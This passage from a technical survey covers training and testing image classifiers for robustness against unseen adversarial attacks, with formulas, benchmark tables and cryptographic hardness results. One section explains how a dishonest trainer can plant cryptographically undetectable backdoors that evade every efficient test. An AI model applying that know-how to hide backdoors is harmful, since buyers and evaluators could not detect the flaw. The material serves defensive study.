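Recent measurements still show these conflicts. *Auto-ART* tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over several norms, and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm, than against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone. The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks were consistently weakest against $\ell_1$ attacks.

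Training on one attack can also affect robustness to another asymmetrically. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an $\ell_\infty$-robust CIFAR-10 network and measured how further training on one attack affected robustness to others, across 21 attacks. Training on $\ell_p$-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour, but training on most semantic attacks reduced $\ell_p$ robustness.

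### Penalising variation in the features

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) studies a learner that trains on a source perturbation set $S$, without access to the larger target set $T$ that the attacker will later use. Montasser and colleagues' learner, by contrast, can query the attacker it will later face.

Let $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ be the average worst-case losses of a network $f$ on the two sets. The network first computes features $h(x)$ and then classifies them with a function $g$. The variation of the features over a set $N$ is the average largest distance between the features of two allowed perturbations:

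$$V(h,N)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Suppose the output of $g$ changes by at most $\sigma$ per unit of change in the features, and the loss by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in that output. Then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The proof compares the worst perturbation in $T(x)$ with the worst one in $S(x)$. Both lie in $T(x)$, so the distance between their features is at most the largest feature distance between any two points in $T(x)$. Multiplying this largest distance by $\rho\sigma$ gives a bound on the difference in loss.

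The bound can be loose. In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues treat the whole network as $h$, so the features are the logits and $\sigma=1$. For the cross-entropy loss, $\rho$ is $\sqrt2$. If the source loss is 0.1 and the variation over $T$ is also 0.1, the target loss is at most 0.24. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.693, so the robust risk is at most 35%. If the variation is 1 instead, the bound on the robust risk exceeds 100%.

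The learner also can't compute the variation over an unknown set. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function $s$, which limits the target variation in terms of the source variation:

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)\quad\text{for every }h\text{ in the class}.$$

This function must be increasing and approach zero as the source variation does. For linear features, doubling the radius of an $\ell_2$ ball doubles the variation, so $s(v)=2v$ works. Changing the norm can increase the variation more. On CIFAR-10, the corners of an $\ell_\infty$ set with a limit of 12/255 lie at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 2.6 from the image. If the source set is an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5, the variation of linear features can grow by a factor of up to 5.2. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists between $\ell_p$ sets for linear features, under a condition on their weights.

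If $S$ contains only the unaltered input, the source variation is zero for every network and gives no information about $T$. The fire alarm example fails for this reason. Between these cases, whether an expansion function exists depends on the class of networks. Dai and colleagues measured the variation of 315 saved versions of 15 networks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation. But the theorem requires a bound that holds for every network training could return, and they leave open whether such a bound exists for neural networks.

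Their method, called variation regularisation, adds the source variation to the adversarial training objective:

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{z\in S(x_i)}L(f(z),y_i)+\lambda\max_{z,z'\in S(x_i)}\|h(z)-h(z')\|_2\Big].$$

PGD searches for the two points $z$ and $z'$ together. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is too large, the network gives almost the same output for very different images and loses accuracy.

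The table gives accuracies in percent, without and with the penalty. The union covers the source set, larger $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations, StAdv and ReColorAdv. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. All four rows use ResNet-18.

| Dataset and source set | Unaltered images | Source attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.83 → 72.91 | 47.47 → 48.84 | 2.48 → 12.59 |
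| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 88.49 → 85.21 | 66.65 → 67.38 | 0.33 → 11.77 |
| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ | 80.56 → 78.01 | 49.63 → 50.80 | 25.68 → 31.82 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 54.94 → 48.97 | 22.74 → 25.04 | 2.42 → 3.48 |

The penalty improved the union accuracy in every row, but on CIFAR-10 the attacks still fooled the networks on more than 87% of images. In the first row, most of the gain came from accuracy against StAdv, which rose from 4.38% to 18.62%. Accuracy against the larger $\ell_2$ perturbations did not improve. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by nearly ten percentage points, a substantial loss for a developer who expects few attacks.

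### Equalising the loss across attacks

Machine-learning researchers face a related problem when a model trained on data from several sources, such as different cameras, has to work on a new one. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treat each attack as such a source. They use a method called risk extrapolation (REx), which adds the variance of the losses to their average:

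$$\min_\theta\ \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^kL_i(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(L_1(\theta),\dots,L_k(\theta)\big).$$

Here $L_i$ is the average loss under attack $i$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose one network has losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8 under three attacks, and another has 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The first has the lower average, 0.8 against 0.9. With $\beta=1$, adding the variance brings the first network's total to 1.31 and the second's to 0.91, so minimizing the total selects the second network.

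The argument is that attackers will switch to whichever attack works best, so a network with one weak spot is vulnerable even if its average loss is low. A new attack may also differ from the training attacks in the same ways they differ from each other, but to a greater degree. This is plausible, but Ibrahim and colleagues prove no bound for unseen attacks and state that their results give no guarantees about attacks outside the evaluation.

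On MNIST, their best network trained on unaltered images and three attacks (PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner). Adding the penalty raised its accuracy against an ensemble of attacks from 3.4%, the best of any baseline, to 25.9%. Its accuracy against the three training attacks together hardly changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%, so the gain came from attacks it had not trained on. Accuracy improved most against a stronger version of DeepFool, from 7.1% to 64.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.0% to 90.0%.

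The ensemble leaves out a PGD attack that Ibrahim and colleagues considered too strong, with a limit of 0.4 instead of the usual 0.3. The network's accuracy against that attack alone was 4.0%.

On CIFAR-10, REx raised accuracy against the whole ensemble to 23.5%, from 16.9% for the best baseline, again without one attack that they considered too strong. That baseline was ordinary PGD training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. It did worst against the Carlini–Wagner attack, at 17.4%, and the REx network had trained on that attack. Against the attacks that none of the networks had trained on, PGD training scored 28.9% and the REx network 27.9%. The improvement against the whole ensemble therefore doesn't show that REx generalises better than PGD training to new $\ell_p$ attacks.

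The results for perturbations without an $\ell_p$ limit are better evidence. The REx network kept 31.8% accuracy under StAdv and 63.5% under ReColorAdv, neither of which it had trained on, compared with 12.1% and 50.5% for PGD training.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added the penalty to multi steepest descent (MSD), a method from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). At every step, MSD tries an $\ell_1$, an $\ell_2$ and an $\ell_\infty$ move and keeps the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised MSD's accuracy against the ensemble from 16.5% to 19.6%, and against attacks that none of the networks had trained on from 27.4% to 30.3%. The second figure is slightly better than PGD training's, but the result was sensitive to when the penalty started and when the learning rate fell.

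### Training against a perceptual distance

A developer can also train on one perturbation set large enough to contain most attacks that people would not notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define such a set with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network processes two images. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of the network's internal activations for image $x$, after rescaling, the distance is

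$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training on all images within a certain LPIPS distance of the original. Bending an image slightly can cause a large $\ell_2$ change, so an $\ell_2$ ball that includes slightly bent images must be very large. LPIPS gives similar distances to attacks that are about equally visible, so a moderate LPIPS radius can include several kinds of attack.

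To check whether LPIPS matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered image one after the other and asked whether they were the same. Across attacks and strengths, the share of people who noticed a difference correlated strongly with the average LPIPS distance ($r=0.94$). This supports LPIPS for the attacks in the study, but an attacker could look for images on which the two disagree.

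PAT's training attack only approximates the inner maximum, as PGD does in ordinary adversarial training, so PAT gives no guarantee for the whole LPIPS set. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a formula for the best single attack step under a linear approximation, but the formula does not bound robust risk.

The next table compares accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent. The model in the second row was trained on whichever of the four attacks in the middle columns was worst for each image. The last column shows accuracy under the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), which searches the LPIPS set more thoroughly than the training attack. In the last row, Dai and colleagues added their variation penalty to PAT.

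| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of the four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| PAT with variation penalty | 72.5 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

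PAT had a higher union accuracy than training directly on the four attacks, although it used none of them. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, it reached 32.5% against a union of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training. However, it was much less accurate than $\ell_\infty$ training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell by about 15 points.

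The LPA results show that PAT did not achieve its objective. LPA reduced accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10, with only half the LPIPS radius used in training, and to 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The robustness to the other attacks is therefore an experimental finding and doesn't follow from robustness on a larger set. The variation penalty tripled accuracy under LPA with almost no further downside, but improved union accuracy by only one point.

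These attacks are also "unseen" in a weaker sense than in Dai and colleagues' definition. They point out that the LPIPS set already contains a large portion of the other sets. Attacks that visibly alter part of an image, such as a sticker on a road sign, can lie outside the LPIPS set.

### Training a network to reject unfamiliar inputs

Adversarial training requires a network to give a confident, correct answer on every perturbation within the training radius. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), suspected that this confidence does not extend well to inputs outside the radius. CCAT instead trains the network to lower its confidence as the perturbation grows. After training, the system rejects any input for which the network's confidence is below a threshold.

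For a perturbation $\delta$, a training radius $\varepsilon$ and $K$ classes, the target is a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all classes. The correct label gets the weight

$$\lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{10}.$$

With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 100% for an unaltered image, about 41% at a tenth of the radius, barely above 10% at half the radius, and exactly 10% at the full radius and beyond. During training, the attack searches for the perturbation that produces the highest confidence in a wrong class, because an attacker has to exceed the confidence threshold.

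Stutz and colleagues prove that CCAT is more accurate on unaltered inputs than ordinary adversarial training for a simple problem with two inputs that have different labels and lie exactly $\varepsilon$ apart. The best classifier under ordinary adversarial training gets the rarer input wrong, whereas the best classifier under CCAT gets both right. The proof doesn't establish robustness to attacks not used in training.

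They rely on experiments for that. They set the threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it would have classified correctly. A rejected attack does not count as an error. The table shows error under attack in percent, where lower is better. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers. Like CCAT, the adversarially trained networks could reject inputs and were trained on half unaltered and half attacked images.

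| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| $\ell_2$, 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| $\ell_1$, 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| $\ell_0$, 10 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

These figures looked very good for unseen norms, but CCAT's error rose sharply when many attempts were combined. On SVHN, the best single attempt against CCAT caused an error of 23.6%, while 84 attempts with seven attacks together caused 39.1%. For adversarial training, the errors were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT was harder to break. But if different attempts keep succeeding on different images, a better attack may well succeed on many more.

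*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) found a stronger attack by also trying different step sizes. Compared with the earlier PGD attack, it lowered CCAT's measured robustness to unseen attacks from 62.3% to 9.1% on SVHN and from 38.2% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10. Most of the apparent robustness on these colour images was therefore due to the weakness of the earlier attack. The drop on MNIST was smaller, from 85.3% to 75.5%.

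There is also a general reason to distrust large gains from rejection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a system with a robust option to reject at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ and never rejects. Suppose the system accepts the original image $x$ and never gives a wrong answer within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The new classifier receives an altered image $z$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ and works as follows:

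1. Search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the system accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ is among them.
2. Return the system's answer on that image. The image lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the answer is correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, so rejection could still be computationally easier. But the search needs no extra training data, so the result is a useful check on published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detection defences and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

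### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have improved union accuracy for norms chosen in advance. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks from a curve between trained networks and selects among them for each input. Its union accuracy over $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, it reached 39.65%, compared with 35.84%. *S2O* (2026) extends an existing method for several norms with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for two choices of radii.

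These results replace the older figures for known norms, but they don't show whether robustness extends to a fourth kind of perturbation. Experiments that leave an attack out of training address this more directly. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained detectors of manipulated images on two attacks and tested them on a third. Training on a wider mix of attacks helped, but the benefit depended strongly on how closely the training and test data matched.

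*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found a similar limit for a spam filter trained on two attacks, one that inserts visible characters and one that uses invisible ones. Against new attacks of the same class, the filter came within 2.3 percentage points of one trained on the full range of attacks, and it did slightly better against two of these attacks. Its robustness was much weaker and less consistent against attacks from a different class, especially those that change how the text is encoded.

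## Restricting the attacker's computing power

Experiments with held-out attacks can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of. A bound on the robust risk does cover them, but it must also cover attackers with unlimited time. An intermediate guarantee, modeled on the standard used in cryptography, would cover every attack that runs within a limited computing time, whether or not it follows gradients. A predictor might meet this standard even if its robust risk is high, as long as the harmful perturbations are too hard for such attacks to find.

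### Efficient attackers

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines the guarantee as a game. A learner trains a predictor $h$ on random examples. The attacker receives a fresh labelled example and may query $h$ and draw more examples. The attacker wins by changing the input, within the allowed distance, so that $h$ gets it wrong. The predictor may refuse an input, and the defender wins if it refuses an altered one.

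The definition needs a series of problems with growing input length $n$. An attacker runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of $n$ bounds its number of steps. For $n=256$, an attack with $n^3$ steps takes about 17 million, whereas trying all strings of 256 bits takes about $10^{77}$. The predictor is computationally robust with risk $R$ if every polynomial-time attacker $A$ satisfies

$$\Pr[A\text{ wins}]\le R+\mathrm{negl}(n),$$

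where $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$, as $2^{-n}$ does.

This family restricts only how long an attacker can search, whereas the first-order family restricts the search method. It includes PGD with a reasonable number of steps, random search, transfer attacks and any fast method invented later, as well as attackers who try a hundred such methods in turn. It excludes first-order attacks that need $2^n$ random restarts.

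*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has a harmful perturbation within a given distance is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method solves every case unless P = NP. This result concerns only the worst case, and attacks may still succeed on nearly every network and input that occur in practice. A guarantee needs a problem that is hard for typical inputs, like the problems cryptography relies on.

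### Perturbations that exist but are too hard to find

Garg and colleagues build such a problem from digital signatures. A signature is a short string that shows who approved a message. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Under standard assumptions, nobody without the secret key can sign a new message in polynomial time. But every message has a valid signature, and an attacker with unlimited time can find it by trying all strings.

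The construction starts with any classifier that is accurate but vulnerable to small changes in its input. Every input comes with a signature and a public key. The new classifier checks the signature, refuses the input if the check fails, and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer.

Suppose the old classifier errs on 5% of unaltered inputs, and an attacker can raise the error rate to 90% by changing 10 bits. The signature has 256 bits, and the attacker may change 1,000 bits in total. An efficient attacker who alters the message can't produce the new signature, so the error rate stays at about 5%. An attacker with unlimited time can change the 10 bits, search for the matching signature, and raise the error rate to 90% with at most 266 changed bits.

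The efficient attacker could also insert its own public key and sign the altered message itself. Storing the key in an error-correcting code prevents this, because the classifier can recover the original key even after the attacker changes 1,000 bits. Each input has a fresh key pair, so anyone can generate training examples and the learner needs no extra information.

A second construction works for classifiers that must always answer. Each input contains $n$ copies of a string, which is a valid signature if the label is 1 and an invalid one if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can't invalidate every copy with the allowed number of changes, and changing the answer from 0 to 1 requires forging a signature. Efficient attackers therefore almost never succeed, while an attacker with unlimited time succeeds on every input with label 0, or half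 of all inputs.

These problems are artificial. In the first construction, the old classifier is as fragile as before, and all the protection comes from the signature, which ordinary photographs don't have. The guarantee also depends on limiting how many bits the attacker can change, since an attacker who can submit any file could replace the whole key. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect a natural task such as image classification.

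They also prove a converse. If efficient attackers succeed noticeably less often than unlimited ones on some task with efficiently generated examples, then one can efficiently generate puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve with more than negligible probability. Solving a puzzle means finding allowed perturbations that fool the classifier on enough of a batch of inputs. The existence of such puzzles would imply P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. So under these conditions, any guarantee that holds only because attackers have limited time depends on an unproven assumption.

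### Data for which hardness does not help

For some data, efficient attackers are nearly as dangerous as unlimited ones. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studies inputs whose $n$ coordinates are independent. If a classifier errs on a constant share of these inputs, a polynomial-time attack can make it err on almost all of them by changing on the order of $\sqrt n$ coordinates.

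Suppose each input is 10,000 fair coin flips and the classifier errs whenever there are at least 5,050 heads, which happens for about 16% of inputs. About 98% of inputs have at least 4,900 heads, so an attacker who can turn up to 150 tails into heads can cause an error on about 98% of inputs. This attacker knows where the errors are. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack works wherever the errors are and only needs to query the classifier, the correct labelling rule and the data distribution. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends the result to classifiers whose initial error shrinks as fast as one divided by a power of $n$.

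This theorem doesn't apply to the signature constructions because a signature depends on the rest of the input. It doesn't apply directly to images either, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other. It also measures an attack only by how many coordinates it changes, so it doesn't cover small changes to every pixel.

### A weakness that efficient tests cannot find

Harmful perturbations that are too hard for attackers to find can also escape testers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer who delivers a model with a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key make the model answer wrongly by slightly changing any input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one without the key. This is true even if honest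 training would have produced a model with no adversarial examples.

Suppose a tester runs PGD, AutoAttack and every other efficient attack they can think of on both models. If the attacks succeeded noticeably more often on the backdoored model, running them would be an efficient test for the backdoor. The success rates must therefore be nearly the same on both models. They are zero on the honest model, so they are close to zero on the backdoored model, even though its robust risk is 100%.

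The attacker with the key also runs in polynomial time, so the model is not robust to every efficient attacker, although every efficient attack devised without the key fails. In one version of the result, seeing some of the altered inputs doesn't help anyone find new ones. A tester can therefore overestimate the model's robustness even with attacks that are as good as any efficient attack without the key.

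The same argument applies to certificates. A valid certificate can't cover a perturbation that fools the model, so an efficient certifier can't issue certificates covering the backdoor's perturbations for the backdoored model. It must also withhold them almost as often for the honest model, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish the two. A smoothed classifier avoids this problem because it is used in place of the delivered model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging the model's output over random noise neutralises backdoors that use perturbations much smaller than the noise. A trainer who knows the noise level in advance may be able to prepare a backdoor that uses larger perturbations.

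The result covers every training procedure when testers can only query the model. When testers can read all the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, not for deep networks trained in the usual way. The theorem also requires a dishonest trainer, so it is not evidence that honest training produces weaknesses of this kind.

### Either a defence or an attack on everyone

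In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) study which learning tasks allow any defence when attacker and defender both have limited computing power. They represent both as circuits and limit the circuits' size, which is roughly the number of elementary operations. The attacker is not confined to a perturbation set and may submit any inputs, but these must look like natural inputs because the defender can flag suspicious ones.

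They prove that every classification task that circuits of size $S$ can learn has at least one of the following:

| Outcome | What exists | Size limits, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | An accurate model whose owner either answers an attacker's inputs mostly correctly or flags them | Defender $S$, attackers below $\sqrt S$ |
| Transferable attack | Natural-looking inputs that cause errors for every defender, whatever model it trains | Attacker $S$, defenders $S$ |
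| Watermark | An accurate model with secret, natural-looking queries that anyone who copies it answers wrongly, so that the owner can prove ownership | Owner $S$, copiers below $\sqrt S$ |

Transferable attacks exist for some tasks. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives a simple example based on public-key encryption. Each natural input contains a public key, a bit in plain text, and the same bit in encrypted form. The correct label is the encrypted bit, which a learner can read from the plain copy. The attacker replaces the plain bit with a random one. No efficient defender can decrypt the label or tell whether the two bits differ, so each errs on about half of these inputs.

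Such attacks are possible only on complex tasks. In the 2024 paper, Głuch and colleagues prove that if the correct rule comes from a class of VC dimension $d$, a defence of size polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ works even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The defence may rely on flagging an attacker's inputs, so the theorem does not guarantee correct answers on those inputs.

The 2025 paper also shows that this classification does not need the watermark. If circuits somewhat smaller than $\sqrt S$ can learn the task, there is either a defence of size about $S$ against all attackers smaller than $\sqrt S$, or a transferable attack of size about $S$ against all defenders smaller than $\sqrt S$.

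The proof treats the problem as a game between one side that picks an attacker and another that picks a defender. The defender scores for correct answers and for flagging the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, either one random mixture of attackers does well against every defender, or one random mixture of defenders does well against every attacker. There are roughly $2^s$ circuits of size $s$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, and a nearly optimal mixture needs only about $s$ of them. The mixture's total size is therefore about $s^2$, which is why the winning side needs the square of its opponents' resources.

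If the defenders win the game, the defence publishes an ordinary accurate classifier and keeps the mixture to check inputs. For each input, it secretly tosses a coin to choose between two tests. One flags the input if the mixture marks it as suspicious, and the other flags it if the mixture's label differs from the classifier's.

This comes close to a guarantee for a whole family of attackers, but it only shows that the mixture exists, and nobody knows how to find it for a realistic task. The constants are also weak. In one example from the 2025 paper, the defence may answer up to 25% of an attacker's inputs wrongly, or more if the flag rates for attacked and natural inputs differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the defender flags 10% of natural inputs, it would need more than a hundred million inputs to detect a difference of 0.005 percentage points.

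Głuch and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb from their 2024 theorem, that $T^2$ operations are enough to build a defence against an attacker limited to $T$ operations, whenever such a defence exists. For an attack with $10^{12}$ operations, that means $10^{24}$, a trillion times as many. They also regard a failed attempt to build a defence with $T^2$ operations as evidence for a transferable attack. This evidence is weak in practice, because the developer may have used the wrong training method.

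The result doesn't extend fully to generative tasks, where an input can have many correct answers, so a disagreement between two answers no longer indicates an error. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a defence nor a transferable attack when the resource gap is slightly less than quadratic. Every correct answer must continue a long computation by many steps. An attacker can feed a published model its own answers, hidden by encryption, until the computation reaches a point that the model cannot continue from. A defender who computes further after receiving the input can still answer, which gives it robustness on this task that no published model of limited size can have. The proof needs several cryptographic assumptions, and it is still open whether a larger gap would guarantee a defence or a transferable attack.

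### Neural networks in use

None of these theorems shows that an ordinary neural network is robust to efficient attackers. The polynomial-time definition doesn't apply to a single network of fixed size, because it only describes how an attack's running time grows with the size of the input. An attack that takes $n^{10}$ steps counts as efficient, but on an image with 3,072 values it would take about $10^{35}$ steps. A developer needs a statement with numbers, such as "no attack with fewer than $10^{18}$ operations succeeds on more than 5% of inputs". Nobody appears to have proved such a statement for a trained network whose robust risk is above that 5%.

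There is also little sign that computational hardness protects trained networks. On the small networks that Tjeng and colleagues fully verified, the exact verifier found harmful perturbations for the images where PGD had missed them, and an attacker could have run the same verifier. For large networks, nobody can measure how many harmful perturbations have not been found.

Signatures can still be useful in practice. If a developer controls both the camera and the classifier, the camera can sign each image with a secret key, and the classifier can reject images without a valid signature. This stops attacks that alter the file between the camera and the classifier, as long as the key stays secret. It doesn't help against someone who puts a sticker on a road sign before the camera takes the picture.

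A buyer shouldn't accept attack results as proof that an untrusted trainer's model is robust, even if the buyer ran the attacks. Rerunning the prescribed training on the prescribed data is safer, but the buyer must also control the random numbers used in it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating only those numbers.

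## Testing a model with attacks kept out of training

For most large networks, attack results are the main evidence of robustness a developer has, but they can't prove that a model is robust. Their value depends on which attacks the testers used, whether the developer had already prepared for those attacks, and how hard the testers tried.

### A test procedure

A fair test of robustness to unseen attackers could work as follows:

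1. Write down the perturbation set, including the size of every kind of change, before running any attack.
2. Group the available attacks by mechanism, and reserve whole groups for the final test.
3. Keep the reserved attacks out of every decision about the model, including the choice of settings, thresholds and stopping point.
4. Run all reserved attacks on the same fresh inputs, and count an input as lost if any attack succeeds.
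5. Give independent testers the full details of the defence and ask them to design an attack against it.
6. Report the effort along with the success rate: steps, restarts, queries, computing time and working time.

If the developer fixes the perturbation set before testing, nobody can drop an attack because it worked too well. Ibrahim and colleagues left out an attack as too strong. Such an exclusion is more convincing if the limit was public before the test.

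An attack's mechanism includes the kind of change it makes, the quantity it is designed to increase and how it searches. PGD with 20 steps and PGD with 100 steps share a mechanism. Ibrahim and colleagues count harder settings of PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner as unseen attacks, together with AutoAttack. For a network trained on the standard settings of the first three, only AutoAttack is a new method, and two of its four components are improved versions of PGD. But two attacks in the same norm can differ a lot. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' training runs on $\ell_2$ PGD perturbations, accuracy against PGD rose while accuracy against the $\ell_2$ Carlini–Wagner attack fell.

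Attacks can influence a model without appearing in its training data. If a developer trains 20 networks and releases the one that does best against the reserved attacks, those attacks are no longer held out. The same is true if the developer changes the model in response to the results.

A system that has a detector as well as a classifier needs to be tested with an attack built to get past both. Standard attacks are designed only to fool the classifier, so a good result against them may only show that the detector was never targeted.

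### What success and failure imply

Suppose an attack fails on all of 1,000 fresh inputs. With a true attack error of $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is 5% for $p=0.3\%$, so the testers can be 95% confident that the attack error is below about 0.3%. In general, the bound is about $3/n$ for $n$ inputs, so a bound of 0.01% requires 30,000 inputs. If the attack succeeds on 10 of the 1,000 inputs, the bound rises to about 1.7%.

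This bound applies to that attack, with that budget, on inputs from the same distribution. It does not limit the success rate of a better attack, which could succeed on all 1,000 inputs.

Running all attacks on the same inputs gives a much tighter bound. If 20 attacks all fail on the same 1,000 inputs, the 0.3% bound covers an attacker who picks the best of the 20 for each input. If each attack instead fails on its own separate 1,000 inputs, a bound that holds for all 20 at once is about 0.6% per attack, so an attacker who can choose among them might succeed on up to 12% of inputs.

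A successful attack gives a lower bound on the robust risk. If testers find harmful perturbations for 100 of 1,000 inputs, the robust risk is at least about 8.5% with 95% confidence. They may tune the attack on those same inputs, because each success is still a perturbed input that the model misclassifies. The bound is valid only if the developer did not use the inputs to build or choose the model.

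### ImageNet-UA

The ImageNet-UA benchmark tests image classifiers against attacks they did not train on. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues provide 19 attacks outside the usual norms, 18 of them new, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). Eight are for testing, and developers may use the other 11 to tune their defences.

Every attack has the same structure as Wong and Kolter's learned perturbation sets, except that the generator is handwritten. Each generator turns an image and a list of numbers $c$ into an altered image, and PGD searches for the most harmful $c$ within an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ limit. In the Wood attack, for example, $c$ controls a pattern of concentric rings laid over the image. Glitch shifts the colour channels in horizontal bands, JPEG alters the compressed version of the image, and Gabor adds patterned noise. Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons,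 Pixel makes blocks of the image coarser, and Snow adds snowflakes. Elastic, the only older attack, warps the image.

Kaufmann and colleagues searched for the most effective step size for each attack and set three levels of distortion. To check that images remained recognisable at the medium level, they asked people to classify them in a multiple-choice task. People classified 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones correctly. They did worst on the Glitch attack, classifying 80.2% of images correctly and marking 16.0% as corrupted or ambiguous, so some of the networks' errors on Glitch may come from images that people also find hard to recognise.

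The attacker has full access to the network and its gradients, and the defender may not use the eight test attacks. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy under these attacks at medium distortion. The table shows ImageNet results in percent, and its $\ell_\infty$ column gives accuracy under PGD with a limit of 4/255. ConvNeXt, ViT and DINOv2 are newer kinds of network than ResNet-50, and DINOv2 was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images.

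| Network and training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ PGD | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ (8/255) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ (5) | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, $\ell_\infty$ (4/255) | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
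| ViT-base, $\ell_\infty$ (4/255) | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

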